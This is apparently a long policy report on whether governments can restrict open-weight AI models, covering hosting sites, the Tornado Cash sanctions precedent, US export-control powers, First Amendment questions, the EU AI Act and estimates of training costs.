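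Wang and colleagues found that Hugging Face, a mainstream American company, was still hosting many of the surviving models. The archive mostly pointed to copies there, and 424 accounts had uploaded all 3,820 of the files that the researchers traced to the site. Four-fifths of the pages holding these files had a missing or empty description, which made them hard for the company to notice because it relies heavily on users to report violations.

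Civitai could remove models only from its own site, whereas a legal ban could bind every American host and punish any that ignored reports. Hosts can also do more when they look for a specific kind of model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites Civitai's report that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models built to produce child sexual abuse material, and was removing another five to ten such models a month. A ban that bound all American hosts would probably make the banned weights noticeably harder to find, though not on torrents or foreign sites.

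### The Tornado Cash sanctions

The closest precedent outside AI is the American attempt to suppress Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users paid a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdrew it to a new address. A cryptographic proof showed that they had made one of the deposits, but not which one. If 1,000 people had each deposited one ether, a withdrawal could belong to any of them (Wu and Bear, *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, 2026).

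On 8 August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury alleged that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. According to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, that included over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. But many users had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Wu and Bear cite a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study estimating that about 70% of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit.

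Companies reacted quickly. GitHub took down Tornado Cash's source code and its developers' accounts, and infrastructure providers blocked access to the service. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, then put a copy of the code back on GitHub for teaching, and the digital-rights group EFF represented him. The Linux news site LWN guessed that there were thousands of other copies. The Treasury later clarified that people could still read and share the code, and GitHub restored it in read-only form, according to The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode*. The program itself kept running on Ethereum because its developers had given up the ability to change or delete it.

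Transactions on three blockchains still fell by more than 90% within a month, according to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025). On Ethereum, weekly activity fell from over 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals to a total in the low hundreds. The analytics firm Chainalysis reported a smaller drop of 68% in incoming funds over the first 30 days, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*.

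Researchers disagree about what happened to the money in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. But *Regulating decentralized systems* (2024), a Swiss National Bank working paper, found that net flows into most pools returned to or exceeded their earlier level. Both studies found lasting falls in transactions and in the variety of users.

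Most of the users who left Tornado Cash after the sanctions were not the ones the Treasury was targeting. The share of depositors who had received their funds from centralised exchanges, which check their customers' identities, fell from about 14% to under 3%. Many law-abiding users seem to have moved to Railgun, a rival that screens deposits for stolen money and whose share of such transactions grew from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. Attackers were still using Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents up to mid-2025, according to another study that Wu and Bear cite. The sanctions did hinder some criminals, who had to switch to other mixers, which the authorities then sanctioned or seized as well.

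This result supports both sides of the argument over weights. Lambert predicts that a ban would drive away legitimate users and leave the attackers, and that is roughly what happened. MacCarthy would point out that a tool nobody could delete lost more than 90% of its traffic. Sanctions do not always reduce use, however. Chainalysis found that the Russian exchange Garantex's average monthly inflows more than doubled after the US sanctioned it in April 2022, presumably because its customers had little to lose in the US.

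On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in favour of six Tornado Cash users who had challenged the sanctions. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that the law lets the Treasury block "property", and that a program nobody can own, or stop others from using, is not property. The Treasury chose not to appeal, and on 21 March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) reports that the Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues" and its own discretion. That August a jury convicted one of the founders over an unlicensed money-transmitting business but deadlocked on more serious charges. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no real rebound in use by June 2025, so the sanctions' deterrent effect continued after they were lifted.

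### Where the comparison with weights fails

A cryptocurrency mixer hides each user's transactions among those of other users, so everyone who left Tornado Cash made the remaining users easier to identify and gave them a reason to leave too. Cristodaro and colleagues liken the result to a bank run. A copy of K3, by contrast, works as well for one person as it does when thousands are running it. A ban might still slow down improvements, because hobbyists rely on each other for software and advice.

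Ethereum also records every transaction in public, so an exchange can see that money came through the mixer and refuse it. Someone who runs a model on a private machine leaves no public record, and any malicious code they write with it usually has no reliable mark showing which model produced it. Both differences suggest that sanctions would suppress private use of weights much less than they suppressed Tornado Cash.

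The comparison with Tornado Cash may be too pessimistic for hosted models. The Ethereum network ran Tornado Cash for anyone who paid the fee, and no single company could shut it off. Most users of a model as large as K3 rent it from a company that can shut off their access. A hosting ban could therefore end paid access to a large model in the US more completely than the Treasury ended access to Tornado Cash.

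### How much use passes through a host

The effect of a hosting ban would depend on how many people use hosting services, and the most quoted evidence on that comes from OpenRouter. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports, without naming a source, that Chinese models account for 45–46% of "enterprise" tokens on the platform. The figure is plausible for mid-2026, but the "enterprise" label is doubtful because OpenRouter also serves individual developers.

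It is also out of date. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion of the 127 trillion tokens on OpenRouter from 7 to 13 September, or 48%. In the week ending 22 November, six Chinese models alone processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Counting less popular Chinese models would raise the share.

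OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries rose from 31% of tokens at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Seven Chinese developers accounted for 83% of the open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

Token counts overstate how far open models displaced closed ones. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. Software agents, which send the same instructions and files back to a model at every step, produced 79% of the tokens in November but only 21% of the requests. A few heavy users running cheap models can greatly change the shares of tokens.

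OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market". Its data exclude traffic that customers send directly to a developer or a cloud company. More importantly for enforcement, the data cover only use that passes through a host, so they cannot show how much use happens on private machines. No comparable count exists for that use.

Some indirect evidence suggests that small models tend to run on home computers and large ones in data centres. Of the altered models that 10a Labs surveyed, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the range that runs most easily on home computers. Large models and long agent tasks are better suited to data centres. Hosts therefore probably process most open-weight tokens, though they perhaps haven't served most of the people who have ever run an open-weight model.

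People who run models at home are also unusually hard to influence through hosts. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA valued privacy, control and freedom from a company's restrictions, and distrusted platforms that might change or withdraw a service. A hosting ban would only confirm that distrust. The study also found that difficult software and the better performance of closed models put people off running models locally.

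Convenience matters a great deal to everyone else. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications built on models without safety training, and 43% mentioned Ollama, a tool that installs a model with one command. Only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications began to increase in mid-2025 as Ollama matured, months before the supply of altered models surged. If ease of installation drives use this strongly, removing the easy route should reduce use, even if people willing to search for the files can still find them.

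Hosts may not remove that route unprompted. Wang and colleagues found one commercial provider selling access to 3,928 of the image models in their study. But OpenRouter listed only 131 providers by late 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. A regulator could manage that number, at least for providers within its jurisdiction.

### Which lever reaches which user

Licences restore little of the control that developers give up by publishing weights. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61% had permissive licences and only 21% had an acceptable-use policy.

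Governments have stronger tools, but those of the United States are less effective abroad. China could do more to restrict future releases by its own developers, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology that would include open weights. No country has yet tried to enforce a general ban on weights, so the estimates below are based on the cases above and on what each kind of user stands to lose.

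| User | Lever with the best reach | How surely it works |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated company, such as a bank | A ban on commercial use, backed by audits and procurement rules | High, since the company has much to lose. Individual employees may still break the rule. |
| Start-up | A hosting ban, plus a ban on commercial use | High if it rents access. Moderate if it runs its own copy, which it can modify and rename, though investors and large customers may ask questions. |
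| Hobbyist | Removal from download sites and one-command installers | Moderate for newcomers. Very low for anyone who already has a copy or knows where to find a torrent. |
| Foreign user | Limits on release by the developer's own government; rules for American hosts with foreign customers | Low for American rules, because foreign hosts can serve the same weights. Potentially high for future Chinese models if Beijing acts, and close to nil for existing ones. |
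| Criminal | Hosts that check customers and close accounts; prosecution for the crime itself | Low to moderate for a model too large to run privately. Very low for a small one. Tornado Cash suggests that determined offenders keep using a banned tool or switch to another. |

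## The legal powers to restrict open weights and their limits

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law restricting open-weight models. An administration that wanted to restrict them had to use powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, mostly to control exports, respond to foreign threats and manage federal purchasing. Each power applies to only some of the people between the developer and the user, and several become much less effective once the weights are public.

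NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists several ways to restrict open weights: a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for companies that receive weights, and a staged release that gradually widens access. The agency warned that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too. It recommended monitoring the models instead of restricting them.

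### Export controls and the exclusion for published material

Export control is the only power the US government has used to shut off an AI model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what Americans may send abroad without a licence. The regulations also cover "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national.

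The regulations generally exempt published material, and Section 734.7 extends this to software that has been widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the exemption to First Amendment values of free access to information. Once a developer has posted weights where anyone can download them, an American can ordinarily send a copy abroad without BIS's permission.

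However, the exclusion is in BIS's own regulations, so BIS can narrow it. The same section already keeps controls on some encryption software and on ready-to-print files for 3D-printed guns, even after someone has posted them online. BIS could amend the section to treat the most dangerous weights the same way. That would give the government a legal claim over public weights but no practical way to get the copies back.

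### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the first export rule on model weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would refuse applications by default. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, did not need a licence for most destinations if the recipient met security conditions. The rule also claimed authority over some closed models trained abroad, because their developers had used chips made with American technology. It put no new limits on foreigners' use of models through an app or an API.

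BIS exempted all open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The judgement about relative power is now dated, because K3 came close to the leading closed models.

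The exemption also loosened the controls on closed models. The National Law Review explains that the rule did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the threshold would have risen as developers published larger models. A closed model derived from open weights was also exempt unless its developer had added at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training. BIS reasoned that it was pointless to control what foreigners could already get elsewhere. Oddly, the rule as written would have let a company publish its weights to the whole world after being refused a licence to send them to a single foreign data centre.

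The rule never had much practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Commerce Department sent a final rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the press release to decide whether the rescission was subject to a law requiring agencies to submit their rules to Congress.

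The rule had not been formally rescinded by mid-2026, although the Harvard essay describes it as rescinded. After the GAO decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the rule's "continued effectiveness" created legal risk, because the government has five years to bring an export case. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier, reported that BIS planned to rescind the rule formally by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

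### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) states that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it.

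Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic later said that the report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

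Commerce first authorised a partial return of Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and on 30 June lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Mythos 5 went to American organisations first, and Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government before extending access to more partners in the United States and abroad.

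The order's legal basis was weak. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company in confidence that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce cited a section about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to nearly all foreigners. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

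The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that letting someone use a hosted model is an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

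A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had disagreed with the directive but obeyed it. Even a directive that might be struck down in court can be effective for a while if the company that receives it controls every copy of the model and does not want to challenge it.

### Before and after publication

The government's case would be stronger for weights than it was for Fable, because even the Harvard essay accepts that access to weights probably counts as a release.

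If Commerce sent a similar letter to an American company a month after the company had published a model, the exclusion for published material would normally cover the weights. Even if BIS had narrowed the exclusion, the company could do little more than delete its own download page.

A letter from BIS a month before publication might well stop the release. The company would still hold the only copies of the weights, and BIS could argue that posting them on a public site sends controlled technology to every country at once. The company's lawyers would answer that posting a file is publication, which the regulations exclude, and a court might agree. But the company would probably hold the weights back while it waited for a ruling, since export violations can be crimes and a release can't be undone.

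Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint for an American developer is the moment before upload, but a Chinese developer such as Moonshot is much harder to stop there. BIS could claim authority over models trained on American-designed chips, as it did for closed models in 2025, but Moonshot would have little reason to ask the US government for permission to publish from Beijing. The United States would have to apply pressure through the chips Moonshot buys or the American companies that carry its models.

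Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes export controls on American open models. It argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, while foreigners could still obtain copies through theft or intermediaries. Export controls would also do little about misuse by Americans. The article recommends instead that developers assess each model's risks under independent oversight and give only vetted researchers access to the most dangerous models.

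### Rules against foreign models

In July some officials suggested using export controls against Chinese open models, as MacCarthy noted in Tech Policy Press. Export law is poorly suited to this because the weights are coming into the country.

BIS's Entity List has the same limitation. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips but would not in itself make it illegal to download K3. If a listing did cut off American access, as Axios's source expected, it would presumably be because large hosts and customers were nervous about relying on a blacklisted company.

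Treasury sanctions, which Bessent threatened in July, go further. They forbid Americans to deal in a sanctioned company's property, and Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces them. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to control "informational materials". Treasury's rules apply this exception to materials that already exist.

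No court appears to have decided whether weights are informational materials. According to the Harvard essay, Fable and its outputs arguably are, and Legion Legaltech made that argument in its lawsuit. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, largely because people use the app to exchange informational materials, and those rulings could hurt the government's case. Published weights already exist in finished form, which also helps anyone challenging a restriction.

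Sanctions might still affect K3 through its licence, even if the weights were exempt. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and signing or paying for it would probably be illegal if Moonshot were sanctioned. Large American hosts would then have to stop selling access or infringe the licence. Hobbyists and companies that run K3 only internally need no such agreement. The Fifth Circuit's ruling on Tornado Cash would help a challenger less here, because Moonshot claims rights in K3, whereas nobody could own the Tornado Cash program.

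Supply-chain rules are better suited to foreign models. Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls. In 2024 Commerce used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. It told existing users they could keep the software without penalty.

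A similar order could prohibit American companies from hosting K3 or building it into products, without restricting private users. It would affect existing copies less than the Kaspersky ban did, because a model stays useful without updates for longer than antivirus software does. The 2019 order also relies on IEEPA, so challengers could raise the Berman Amendment again.

The government has the most freedom over its own purchases, as with the order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. Procurement rules can also affect what companies use outside their government work. Since 2020, agencies have generally been unable to sign contracts with companies that use Huawei equipment as an important part of any system, even one unrelated to the federal contract. If Congress wrote a similar rule for Chinese models, every federal contractor would have to choose between the models and its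 government business. Courts can limit this power, though. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that a court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

### Whether weights are speech

A developer or host could also challenge a restriction under the First Amendment. The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s the State Department required a licence to export encryption systems. It refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, share the source code for his algorithm, Snuffle, or an academic paper about it. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that the code and the paper were both speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, recounts the case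 in Lawfare.

The precedent is weaker than people often suggest. An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did.

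Rozenshtein thinks weights have an even weaker claim to protection as speech than source code. Programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading a model's weights. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in comments to NTIA that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does, and that people who publish them therefore have a protected interest. The Institute's reading of "speech" seems less natural, though courts have not ruled on it.

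Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the reasoning about function to AI. It defends a bill that would stop developers from sharing weights only if they could not certify that the model was reasonably safe. The bill would restrict weights because they enable dangerous abilities, and courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, is much more sceptical of regulation. He argues that most current proposals restrict particular content, so they must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. He expects them to fail. His main examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. Those rules concern what a model tells people, so his argument applies less clearly to a rule about who may receive a model's weights.

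Whether a rule survives a First Amendment challenge may also depend on whether it covers more than the weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. They still classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that the law should treat the components of an AI system separately, not treat openness as all or nothing. A rule that restricted only the release of weights would be easier to defend than one that also stopped the developer from publishing its research.

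*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends planning for the possibility that weights are speech. Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts eventually require them.

The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must either issue the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The government must prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. Later cases require officials to follow definite standards, so they cannot refuse a licence simply because they dislike the applicant.

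A licensing office for weights could follow these rules, for example by testing each model against published limits within 30 days, though a complicated biological evaluation might be difficult to finish in that time. The June directive fell far short of the rules. Commerce acted in secret and without warning, set no public standard, and left Anthropic to persuade officials to change their minds.

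### The Supreme Court's recent rulings

*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Several recent cases support this argument about executive power, but the Court has been more willing to allow regulation in speech cases.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The administration had relied on the act's power to "regulate" importation, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight." The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) describes the holding as narrow, because the Court treated tariffs as taxes, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. A ban on importing a Chinese model would not fail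 for that reason, since IEEPA expressly allows the president to prohibit some imports. But the ruling gives lower courts a reason to be suspicious when a president claims a large new power from the act's general language.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court also weakened BIS's position by telling judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. If a developer challenged an order against publication, BIS would have to persuade the judge that its reading of "export" was the best one, not just a reasonable one.

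The speech cases are more promising for regulators. In 2024, the justices touched on AI in two cases about social media moderation. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* observed that almost every justice seemed to doubt that using AI tools for moderation was protected speech. These were passing remarks, so they don't show how the Court would rule on weights.

The TikTok case is a more useful precedent. In January 2025 the Court upheld an act of Congress that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. The Nation (2025) noted that individual users would not face prosecution. Congress could similarly prohibit American companies from distributing or hosting a foreign model. But the Court accepted the TikTok law mainly because the app could collect data about Americans for China, and a copy of K3 on an American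 server need not send Moonshot anything. The government would probably have to show that the model posed some other serious danger, such as helping with cyberattacks.

A specific statute looks much more likely than an emergency order to survive a court challenge. Courts blocked the first attempt to restrict TikTok, which relied on emergency powers, but upheld the later act of Congress.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

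The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill from 2024 that never became law, would have strengthened the government's power to restrict models before their weights are published. It would have amended the export-control statute to let Commerce require licences for exporting AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The bill defined these systems by what they could do, so a model would have stayed within its scope even after its weights were published. It would also have let Commerce restrict the help Americans give foreigners in developing such systems.

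Senator Josh Hawley introduced the much broader Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. Just Security reports that it would ban the import of all AI models from China and the export of all models to China, including open ones. Read literally, the import ban could apply to someone who downloads K3 at home, and a ban is hardest to enforce against private use. The export ban would also create a problem for American developers, since any model they post for open download is available in China.

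The three main frontier AI proposals of late 2026 concentrate on dangerous models rather than Chinese ones. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They would affect open weights in different ways:

| Proposal | What it would add | What this would mean for open weights |
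|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The power to block a model would matter mainly before publication. |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A regulator could act while the developer still held the only copies. |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | A developer could face claims over copies it cannot monitor. Much would depend on who was liable after a stranger altered the model. |

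The last column assumes that each proposal would apply to an open-weight model as it does to a closed one. Foreign developers would still be hard to reach under all three. A Chinese company could ignore the approval process unless American hosts also had to refuse unapproved models, as MacCarthy wants.

Testing is voluntary under current federal policy. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can choose whether to give the government access to certain frontier models before release, Faegre Drinker reports. Several states have passed binding laws, including California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further and covered open models,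 but the governor vetoed it after strong opposition.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules that cover open-weight models directly. It applies to any company, including a Chinese one, that offers a general-purpose model on the European market. Developers of these models must prepare technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

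Open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. K3 may not qualify, because a licence that requires separate commercial terms for particular uses is too restrictive under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

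Any model that poses "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would pass the Act's threshold at about 16 trillion tokens and the threshold in the American rule of 2025 at ten times as many.

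The security duty makes little sense for weights anyone can download, but the duties to test and reduce risks still apply. A developer may publish a model that meets them, so they don't amount to a ban. They also don't easily transfer to others who obtain the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. This adds to the gap Gomes identified in the rules on removing safeguards.

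The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Graylin and Rosenwasser list a maximum of 7% or €35 million, but that applies to banned uses of AI, not to general-purpose models.)

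These powers give the Commission more authority over an open release than any American agency clearly has, but that authority applies mainly to the developer. A company with European customers has a reason to comply, while a laboratory that only posts free weights has less to lose by refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, concluded that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for models that nobody can withdraw after release and whose safeguards users can bypass.

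## What it costs to train a near-frontier model

The EU's threshold and the unenforced American one both count the arithmetic operations in a single training run. For recent open-weight models, renting the hardware to perform them costs between a few million and a few tens of millions of dollars at market rates. Developers spend far more in total, and people who disagree about whether training is cheap are often referring to different costs.

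The cost of a final training run is the cost of renting chips for the run that produces the released model. R&D compute also includes earlier experiments, generating training data, failed runs, and models that are never released. A company's total spending adds salaries, purchased data, and the servers that run its models for customers. The price of the hardware is a separate figure, because a developer can rent chips for three months or buy them and use them for years.

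DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million, the best-known figure in the debate. That figure covers only the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, roughly 900 times as much, but that total covered far more than one run.

### Pricing a final run

Of the roughly six operations that training takes per active parameter for each token, two (a multiplication and an addition) go into the model's prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the weights afterwards. The rest is division and rent:

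cost = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (useful FLOP per second × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, training takes 6.25 million chip-hours, which cost $12.5 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. About 2,900 chips would finish training in 90 days. Buying those chips at an assumed $40,000 each, including their share of servers and networking, would cost about $116 million, or nine times the rental cost.

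The useful speed is the hardest input to estimate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, assumes that developers get 15% to 35% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used, and that renting one costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. The example model would cost $11 million at the highest speed and lowest rent, and $51 million at the lowest speed and highest rent.

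The formula can be checked against DeepSeek's own figures for V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* reports that training used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.788 million H800 hours. With the speed and rent from the example, the formula predicts 2.3 million hours and $4.6 million, 18% below DeepSeek's figures. That is close enough to trust the arithmetic, but it doesn't confirm the price, because DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per hour and left out all earlier research and experiments.

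The formula also explains why Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3 on about the same number of tokens. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times V3's 37 billion.

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies a training cost of about $4.1 million. Press reports put the cost of a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments (Lv, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, 2025).

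Developers have published enough about several 2026 models to estimate their training costs in the same way. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the token counts for DeepSeek's two V4 models, and NVIDIA lists their active parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from a university in Abu Dhabi. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that SK Telecom built with support from the South Korean government. Neither project is related to Kimi K2. All the costs below use the speed and rent from the example. The token count for Kimi K3 is an assumption.

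| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Estimated cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | $3.3 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | $3.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $13.5 million |
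| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10^25 | $26 million |

SK Telecom's plan gives an independent figure for the first row. The company budgeted about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 860,000 chip-hours. Even at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the total is only $3.4 million.

A model's total size is a poor guide to its training cost. The K2-Horizon team trained a model with 32 billion parameters, all of them active, on more tokens than its 375-billion-parameter flagship. The smaller model took nearly twice as much computation to train. At the low end, the two Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) would have cost less than $1 million each, but they are far too small to be near the frontier.

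The estimates are probably low, mainly because the formula works well for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but badly for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes long attempts at a task and learns from the scores, so the chips spend most of their time generating text, which they do less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume the chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed during this stage in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, so their estimate for it is rough. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times more computing for pre-training than for all later stages, including reinforcement learning, but developers began scaling up those later stages rapidly in late 2024.

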